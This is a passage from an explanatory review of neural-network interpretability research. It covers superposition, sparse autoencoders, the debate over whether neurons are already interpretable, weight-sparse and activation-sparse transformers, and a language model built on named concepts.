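*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this fact to explain why wider language models predict better. In its toy model, when overlap was strong, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for many different distributions of feature frequency. When overlap was weak, the decline depended much more on how common the features were. Several families of open language models showed a similar pattern.

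Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model's residual stream, not in its neurons. Language models are transformers, and the residual stream is a shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds its results to. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which contains the neurons. A model has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so some overlap in the stream is unavoidable. But that doesn't mean an individual neuron in an MLP has to mix unrelated concepts.

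*Features*, a chapter of an online book on interpretability, describes "incidental" polysemanticity, in which a neuron mixes features even though the network has enough neurons for every feature. For example, a neuron's random starting weights may favour two features. If these rarely occur together, training can strengthen both without raising the loss much. A larger network would not necessarily remove such mixtures.

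### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is the main cause, researchers need to recover the overlapping directions before they can read a layer. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activity of the first:

z = max(0, Ea + c)

a′ = Dz + d

loss = ‖a − a′‖² + λ × Σ zᵢ

Here a lists the activities in a layer of the original network. The columns of D are a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the entries in a, and z gives the amount of each direction. The penalty is the same one NOTEARS applies to links, but here it applies to activity, so most entries of z are zero on any one input.

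In the pentagon, a perfect dictionary would have five entries. When only feature 1 is on, the two numbers in h match one dictionary entry with an amount of 1. They also match the sum of its two neighbours with an amount of 1.618 each, but the penalty is then more than three times as large, so training leads to the single entry. A person or a language model can then name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

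A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity without showing how the layer produced it. A transcoder also has a sparse list z in the middle, but it receives the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. Researchers can replace the MLP with a transcoder and trace how entries in one layer affect entries in the next. Cross-layer transcoders add their outputs to several later layers, which can shorten the paths between entries.

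Both tools give researchers a model of the network, and that model can be wrong. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 how much worse a language model gets when the best available sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its residual stream at one layer. He thought the language model would usually predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Replacing several layers, as a study of whole circuits requires, could make this worse. He also warned that the usual scores hide the problem, since a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, who later worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, agreed that computation was a better measure but wanted a separate score for how well people could explain the autoencoder's entries. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it was hard to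 convert loss into computation reliably.

Designs have improved since then, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists several faults. Some dictionary entries never activate, and others duplicate each other. A broad entry can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In what researchers call absorption, an entry for "begins with e" might stay off for "elephant" because an entry for elephants activates instead. The entry's name then looks right on most examples but fails on some it should cover.

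Dictionaries also vary with the random numbers used to start training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model. Dictionaries trained from different starting points shared only about 30% of their entries. The rest may still describe real patterns, because the same activity can have more than one sparse description. But researchers can't treat such a dictionary as the network's own list of concepts.

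Good scores on the common summary measures are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder's entries reflect something the network learned. Sparse autoencoders can produce readable entries even from a network with random weights, possibly because the text itself has an overlapping structure that such a network passes on. A stricter check is to use them on a network whose units are already known.

Dictionaries have a mixed record on practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), used dictionary entries to classify text in 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. The entries sometimes did better than simpler methods that worked directly on the network's activity, but not consistently. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples has little reason to train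 a dictionary first. Dictionaries remain more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

All this effort assumes that the network's own neurons are too tangled to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, dated 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that they mostly aren't, and that the field misread its main evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron a famous example of a polysemantic neuron.

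Cammarata looked at the neuron's images again and concluded that they shared a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. This explanation also fits the report in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) that the neuron fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. The same article says Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. "V shape" may therefore be the best short name for what the neuron detects without being a complete description.

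Cammarata also reconsidered the circuit that he and Chris Olah had used in 2019 as their example of superposition. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" there temporarily, later neurons should combine those dog neurons to recover it. Cammarata says that none of them do, and that he knows of no other published circuit that fits the description.

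Cammarata's new experiments on InceptionV1 are stronger evidence than either reinterpretation. In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network with standard improvements to its architecture but kept its size and training data the same, and by his count 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, rather than the greater mixing of unrelated concepts that superposition predicts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car where a large one has several. People judged which neurons were interpretable, so this result depends on their standards, but changing the architecture alone should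 not have helped so much if a shortage of neurons were the main problem.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then extends it step by step to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated. Another neuron fired on "pr" and on strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

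### Counting poles in Qwen3-32B

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers:

activity = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

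Here x is the layer's input, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU(v) = v / (1 + e^(−v)). SiLU acts as a gate, leaving large positive numbers nearly unchanged and reducing very negative ones almost to zero. The other factor can have either sign, so the neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds its activity times a fixed list of numbers, w, to the residual stream, so negative activity adds a negative multiple of w and can have a different function from positive activity.

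The audit's 90% is a share of poles, so it does not mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two readable poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have two jobs in total. This is a small inconvenience for someone reading the model, because the sign shows which description to use, but counting the poles separately makes the headline number look better.

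Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on how strong activity must be to count, and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included the percentage because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number, and he considers it a "broad pointer". In smaller samples he examined more closely, he estimated that about 97% of strong activity was not an arbitrary mixture.

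Comparisons with earlier results are even less exact. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older language model, interpretable by its most generous measure. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons, and the researchers tested how well it predicted the neuron's activity on text. Only 5,203 explanations accounted for more than half of the variation, the threshold for counting a neuron as interpretable. Comparing 1.7% with 90% therefore means comparing different models, neurons with poles, and a test of prediction with a judgement about meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz is enthusiastic about the essay but rejects the comparison for broadly the same reason.

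Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This figure and the earlier 1.7% are for the same model, and chance would shift a sample of this size by only about four percentage points either way. But the tests differ, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short sentence fails to predict most of its weaker activity. Some of the rise therefore comes from better tools and some from a looser standard. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

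### Nanda's objections

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also told the Hindustan Times that understanding some of what a neuron does would not guarantee a complete picture, since neurons might do something harmful in combination.

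The complaint about definitions is serious because people are good at finding common threads. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, unintentionally illustrates this. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. A neuron that really detected Italian products would be easy to understand, but a determined reader could probably find a link between five things chosen at random.

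Cammarata answers that the disagreement about counting matters less than why things share a neuron. He thinks "polysemantic" often describes an observer who has not yet found the right explanation, and he would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a group of meanings. He also suggests describing neurons by how they direct the flow of information through the network instead of by a noun. These suggestions are reasonable, but they give the interpreter more freedom, so a description chosen to fit the examples that activate a neuron needs to predict its activity on examples the interpreter has not seen.

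### Tests of prediction

Cammarata's colleagues published the technical paper that he had promised on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a different model, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced what makes each neuron fire and what later neurons do with the result, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This finding is weaker than the 90% claim, and they acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

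Its best evidence is a prediction test. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts, but that comparison is not very demanding. If a neuron responds to Colorado, for instance, the model can reject most random passages because they are about something else. Texts about neighbouring states would be a harder test.

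The researchers also switched neurons off, which harmed the model's predictions, and then replaced the neurons' strong activity with values simulated from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best. In a third test, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Knowing only a vague common theme would probably not have been enough to write such texts. These results are much harder to dismiss than the percentages in the essay, though they apply mainly to strong activity.

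Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activity is most of what matters. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. But Bushnaq's warning about loss also applies here. If loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of training computation, as early measurements on language models suggested, a 2.9% rise cancels the benefit of training with about 1.8 times as much computation. An average over ordinary text could also hide a larger effect on rare behaviour.

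inneratom-ai, a little-known group, tested how far this sparsity extends in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). It allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models, 17 of them dense. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other dense families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

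The group also found that the original test left out a "shared expert" that runs on every token. When it was included, the Goodfire model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. A neuron that receives only computer code, for example, has fewer chances to respond to anything else. The group hasn't yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, and its work has not been peer reviewed. It also measured how many neurons a model uses, not what those neurons mean, so the post's title is stronger than its results support. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a finding from one mixture-of-experts model holds for dense networks.

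### Reading a neuron by its output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports Cammarata more directly. It examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is active in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with religion, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output.

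Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and the model usually got a fact wrong only after changes to many of them. However, the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Similarly, the distributed patterns in the work of Hinton and colleagues could be spread out without being arbitrary.

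The 1% rate covers only mixtures within single cases. A higher share of neurons could still do different things in different contexts, so the rate doesn't confirm the 90% figure. It does suggest that interpreters often misjudged neurons because they looked only at the inputs.

Neurons can be used without training a second network, and they perform respectably. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

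Most of these tests use fairly ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for experiments on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. One proposal is to invent a random POMDP, show the model a series of observations, and ask it to predict the next one. A description of a neuron would be useful in such a test only if researchers could learn more from it than from reading the prompt. These cases are particularly relevant to a learning agent, which has to deal with situations its designers did not foresee.

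### What would follow for dense networks

If Cammarata is right, one of the main arguments against dense networks fails, namely that training leaves their units without meanings of their own. Designers would have less reason to give up accuracy for cleaner units, and sparse autoencoders would be optional for MLP layers instead of a necessary first step. Sparse models would still have fewer nodes and links, and their designers can choose many of the names in advance. In the largest Gemma model, by contrast, an engineer would have to consider hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, even if every neuron had a good label.

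The evidence so far better fits a more limited version of his claim. Many neurons in language models have a recognisable function when they are strongly active, and researchers gave up on them too early. Their weak activity is harder to describe, some neurons do mix unrelated things, and nobody has shown that the descriptions stay accurate on unusual inputs. On this view, an engineer could often find the neurons behind a known fault by reading their descriptions, but concluding that a fault is absent because no description mentions it would be much riskier.

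Neurons also make up only part of a transformer. Tens or hundreds of thousands of them write to the residual stream, which has only a few thousand dimensions, so their directions must overlap even if each neuron has one clear function. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as fairly sparse and tractable but expects other methods to work better for the residual stream and for attention. In the stream, one concept may need several dimensions. A vision model's "rabbit", for example, can occupy a small space in which the ears and the face have different positions, so a dictionary with one direction per entry would split it across several entries.

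## Can a network be trained so that each node has one meaning, and what does that cost?

Sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions both start from a trained network. A designer can instead change the training so that the network is less likely to mix concepts in one node. One method limits how many connections each node can have, and another limits how many nodes can be active at once. A third gives the network a long list of named concepts and trains it to use them. Each method requires extra computation, reduces accuracy somewhat, or does both.

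### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues limited the links between nodes in language models they trained on Python code. The models roughly follow GPT-2's design, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels.

Training starts with a dense network. At each step, a gradient method updates all the weights, and the program then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it kept two weights from a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.2, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02, they would be 0.9 and −0.7. The fraction kept starts at 100% and usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, it ends at about 1 weight in 1,000.

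The program still computes a gradient for every position in the matrix, so a weight set to zero can become nonzero again if an update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. Training therefore searches for the right links as well as their strengths. NOTEARS did this with a penalty, which also weakened the links it kept. Gao and colleagues' rule does not weaken the links it keeps, and in a small test it gave slightly better predictions than a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights.

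Limiting the number of links favors keeping concepts separate. Each neuron that uses a concept needs about 20 links to read it if the concept is spread over 20 channels, but only one if it has its own channel. Giving concepts their own channels therefore leaves more links for other purposes.

Gao and colleagues restrict the model's activity as well as its links. At many points inside each layer, the model passes on only the strongest quarter of the values. This mild limit helped, but a much stricter one gave a worse combination of accuracy and readability. The model also has one dense part, a table with a score for every pair of successive tokens. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. These entries are easy to interpret, and because of the table, the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which.

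### Cutting out a circuit

Having few links doesn't prove that a model is readable, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tests in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one test, it has to end a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

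For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node here is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ, called its mask:

value of node i = xᵢ if τᵢ > 0, otherwise the average of xᵢ over the training text

Freezing a node at its average is called mean ablation. It removes whatever the node would have conveyed about the current input but keeps its value within a normal range. The program leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the masks to minimise

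task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets the price of a node. The switch at τᵢ = 0 has no slope, so the program treats it as a smooth S-shaped curve when it calculates gradients. The finished circuit has to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. Before measuring this, the program also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, a step that Gao and colleagues are not sure is justified in general.

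They then compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. In the reverse test, they ablated only the circuit, and the model did very badly on the task. By this measure, the circuits are both sufficient and necessary. Critics have since questioned whether the circuits are faithful to what the whole model does, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than circuits.

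### Closing a quotation

Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and its main parts are two neurons and one attention head.

In an attention head, each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head takes a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on tokens whose keys best match the query.

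Suppose the code so far is `print("hello` and the model has to close the string. In this model's vocabulary, the opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it form a single token. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to that token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign gives the type of quotation mark.

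In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head puts most of its weight on the opening mark rather than on "hello", and copies the type to the last token. A positive number there makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single one more likely.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. With so few other edges, a researcher might be able to find such a circuit by following edges, without a task to guide the search. Across all the training text, one node in the circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this node because it is unusually clean.

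### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or, if it is inside another list, two. The model learned a cruder method than a programmer would probably use. A programmer would keep a count, adding one for every opening bracket and subtracting one for every closing bracket.

Each opening bracket activates a few detector channels. An attention head with a query close to zero then gives every token the same weight, so it averages these channels over the text so far. It writes the average to one channel, which serves as the measure of nesting depth. A second attention head compares the depth with a threshold and favours two closing brackets only if the depth is above it. In simplified form, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

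Confusing an average with a count leads to two mistakes. Suppose the detector is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.07.

| Text so far | Average | Closing brackets chosen | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested list, 2 opening brackets in 20 tokens | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Nested list, 2 opening brackets in 100 tokens | 0.02 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list, 1 opening bracket in 20 tokens | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
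| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket, 2 in 20 tokens | 0.10 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in practice. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice. On long nested lists, the value in the depth channel fell as the list grew, and both the circuit and the complete model started to output one bracket instead of two. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

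This is the paper's best evidence that the explanation is right, because a made-up explanation of the circuit would be unlikely to predict a failure that nobody had been looking for. The result for dense models is more ambiguous. They may use the same averaging method, but a model could make mistakes with brackets in a long text for other reasons.

The simple description also leaves a lot out. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons missing from the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without a task to start from.

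Their third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the point in the code where the variable is assigned. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that point and retrieve the type. They say they only partly understand this circuit.

### Trading accuracy for smaller circuits

Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights, or links between nodes, has smaller circuits and predicts better. If a million links connect 10,000 nodes, each node has 200 on average, since every link has two ends. With 40,000 nodes, the average falls to 50. The wider model can still do whatever the narrower one could, because it can place its links in all the same positions and many others.

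Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. A model can also improve on one measure of readability and get worse on another. Gao and colleagues tested whether they could replace each node in a circuit with a two-valued switch, because a person would then need to explain only when the node is on, not how strongly. Sparser models had smaller circuits, but their nodes were generally harder to replace with switches, although the results were noisy. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels: one for text outside any list, one for text inside one list and one for text inside two.

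Circuits for more complex tasks still contain nodes with several functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of this mixing may be efficient. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of dictionary entries.

Size is a more serious limit. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge a year later. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used the same method to train models with about 416 million weights to choose steps in formal mathematical proofs. Some of that training used reinforcement learning, so the method can also produce a policy. But at most 90% of these models' weights were zero, so even the sparsest were about 100 times denser than OpenAI's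 sparsest models.

According to Gao and colleagues, a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as a dense model of comparable ability.

### Why scattered zeros waste a graphics processor

Graphics processors fetch a matrix from memory in rectangular tiles, and special units called tensor cores multiply whole tiles at once. This makes it hard to skip the zeros in a model with only 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, even though such a model should need very few multiplications.

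When the nonzero weights are scattered, a tile of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 of them on average. The processor can therefore almost never skip a tile, and 99.9% of its multiplications are by zero.

A processor also has general-purpose units that can handle single weights, but they are much slower. On Nvidia's H100 chip, tensor cores carry out about 989 trillion operations per second, and all the other units together carry out about 60 trillion. Based on arithmetic alone, the general-purpose units should be faster overall when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time, and Gao and colleagues report that the general-purpose units are faster when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

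Tensor cores can run faster when at least two weights in every group of four are zero. This at most doubles the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got a smaller speedup.

Training is even harder to speed up. Choosing which zeroed weights to make nonzero again requires a gradient for every weight, and calculating those gradients means multiplying two dense matrices, however sparse the model is. The training method also keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, and dropping most of these averages made the model noticeably worse. For reasons like these, Gao and colleagues didn't use their faster sparse-matrix routines during training. Some of the extra computation therefore comes from engineering problems, which they think other researchers can solve.

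They don't expect new chips to remove the rest, because a chip that sends each weight separately to the right place needs extra wiring, which leaves less room for arithmetic. This is more pessimistic than the hope that special chips for irregular graphs could make sparse learners competitive. But the argument only concerns how many useful operations a chip can do per second. A sparse model could still match a dense one in total computing time if it needed far fewer operations, though nobody has yet shown this for models of equal ability.

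### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the ability of today's best models, and they don't propose them as replacements. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an account for general readers, calls the work "a very ambitious bet". To reduce the compute required, it suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and developing more efficient training methods.

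Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction with what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention block and each MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's channels, and a decoder translates it back. Part of the loss measures how well the translations match the real activity. Another part measures how well hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, match the dense model's predictions.

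A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are the sparse model's channels, except that a few weights connect these channels across layers. A researcher can follow those weights to see how one channel affects another.

To test the idea, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the channel that records the type of quotation mark and changed its value to the one for a single mark. They then used the bridge to translate this change and apply it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that records whether a line begins with a word such as "while", which requires a colon at the end of the line. The dense model's output shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly. These results are encouraging,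 but two tests in a small model don't show that bridges capture most of what a dense model does.

Gao and colleagues see two main uses for the method. One is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for circuits that might recur in larger networks. As modest evidence that circuits could recur, they found that sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens poorly, with about as much agreement as between two dense models that started from different random weights. The other is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take less computation than explaining everything a large model does.

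### Few active neurons instead of few links

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activity of neurons but left the connections between them dense. Elhage and colleagues tried something similar in 2022 with SoLU, a function that makes strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. SoLU reduced average activity but didn't force neurons to zero, and Elhage and colleagues noted that a neuron's other meanings could survive in its weak activity.

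The newer design sets an exact limit. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(max(0, V_in x))

where V_in and V_out are dense grids of weights and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most K fixed lists of numbers, one for each active neuron. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. In the main version, each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only 8 of them can be active on any one token.

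Korznikov and colleagues measured readability with another language model, GPT-4o-mini. For each of 100 random neurons, they gave it the passages that activated the neuron most, and it wrote a description of the neuron. It then used only the description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of the 20 passages activated it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
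|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The last two rows show that most of the improvement comes from the limit on activity, not from the extra neurons. The researchers also looked at 20 random neurons in the sparse model and found a recognisable pattern in each. One responds to loud noises, another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising.

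Two differences may explain why dense neurons scored low here even though Cammarata claims that most neurons already have one main meaning. He studied much larger networks, and his colleagues based their descriptions on experiments, while GPT-4o-mini only read the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. A better interpreter might have raised all four scores, though it is hard to see why it would have removed the gap between them.

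Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 neurons left on, this probability stays at 95% of its original value, and with only those 11 switched off, it falls to 20%. Over 16 such prompts, the typical circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit covers one sentence and leaves the attention heads untouched, so its size isn't comparable with that of OpenAI's circuits. In some cases, other neurons can also support the same prediction. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" in a sentence about brushing hair, but switching them off left 90% of the probability intact.

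### The price in width

The sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of the dense model with 1,024, so its MLP layers have 8 times as many weights. The program has to compute the input of all 8,192 neurons to find the 8 strongest, but it then multiplies the output weights of only those 8. By this count, the sparse MLP layers need about 4 times as much arithmetic as the dense ones, far less than the factor of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse models.

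Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and activity limits and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the width of the residual stream. According to the formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. The researchers conclude that very sparse transformers may be able to predict as well as denser ones, since mixture-of-experts models already get 8 to 64 times more width with little extra compute.

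That conclusion is too optimistic. The factor of 2.3 compares a sparse model with an even sparser one, while going from a dense model to a sparse one took a factor of 8. Very wide layers also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons and 8 active at a time, almost 23% never did anything useful, even though the program regularly reset inactive neurons to random weights. All the models were tiny and learned from simple stories, with few of the abstract concepts that a capable model needs. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for large models.

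### Testing other tools on known neurons

A network with readable neurons can be used to test tools meant to find a network's real parts, because its parts are already known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer of their model, each with a dictionary of 8,192 entries and 8 active at a time, the same numbers as in the layer. They then compared the vector each neuron writes to the residual stream with its closest dictionary entry, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

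The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. These correspond to angles of about 45° and 62°, so neither tool recovered the neurons exactly. The transcoder also scored higher with other settings, including some that no longer matched the layer's limit on activity. The result counts against sparse autoencoders in particular, because the layer's output was a sparse sum of fixed directions, as the method assumes. An autoencoder could have represented those directions perfectly, but training led it to a different dictionary that also reproduced the output fairly well.

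In another experiment, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer of 8,192. For each dense neuron, they measured its average activity when each sparse neuron was active. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's activity by this measure. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon". Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones.

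This is the result expected from superposition when many concepts have to fit into a smaller layer. But the dense layer was forced to mix concepts, because it was trained only to copy a layer with 8 times as many neurons. The dense model trained directly on the stories reached the same loss as the sparse model using 1,024 neurons per layer, and it may have learned concepts that fit that number better. The experiment shows that compression can produce heavily mixed neurons, but it doesn't show that ordinary training usually does.

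### A larger model with named concepts

Neither kind of sparsity determines what the nodes will mean, so someone still has to interpret and name them after training. Guide Labs instead chose the names before training. In February 2026 it released a language model with 8 billion parameters, which it describes as the first that can trace every token to concepts a person understands (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the technical details.

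Guide Labs first used other models to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, such as gradient descent or Mediterranean cuisine. The language model itself is an ordinary dense transformer until its last step. (It generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always adding one at the end.) The last layer's activity h then goes through a concept module, which splits it into three parts:

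h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each Kᵢ is a learned direction for a named concept, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active the concept is. The Uⱼ are directions for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which emerge during training, and ε is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active on each token.

The score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so we can calculate each concept's contribution exactly. For example, if at full strength the direction for "dessert" adds 2 points to the score of "cream", then at an activity of 0.9 the concept contributes 1.8 points.

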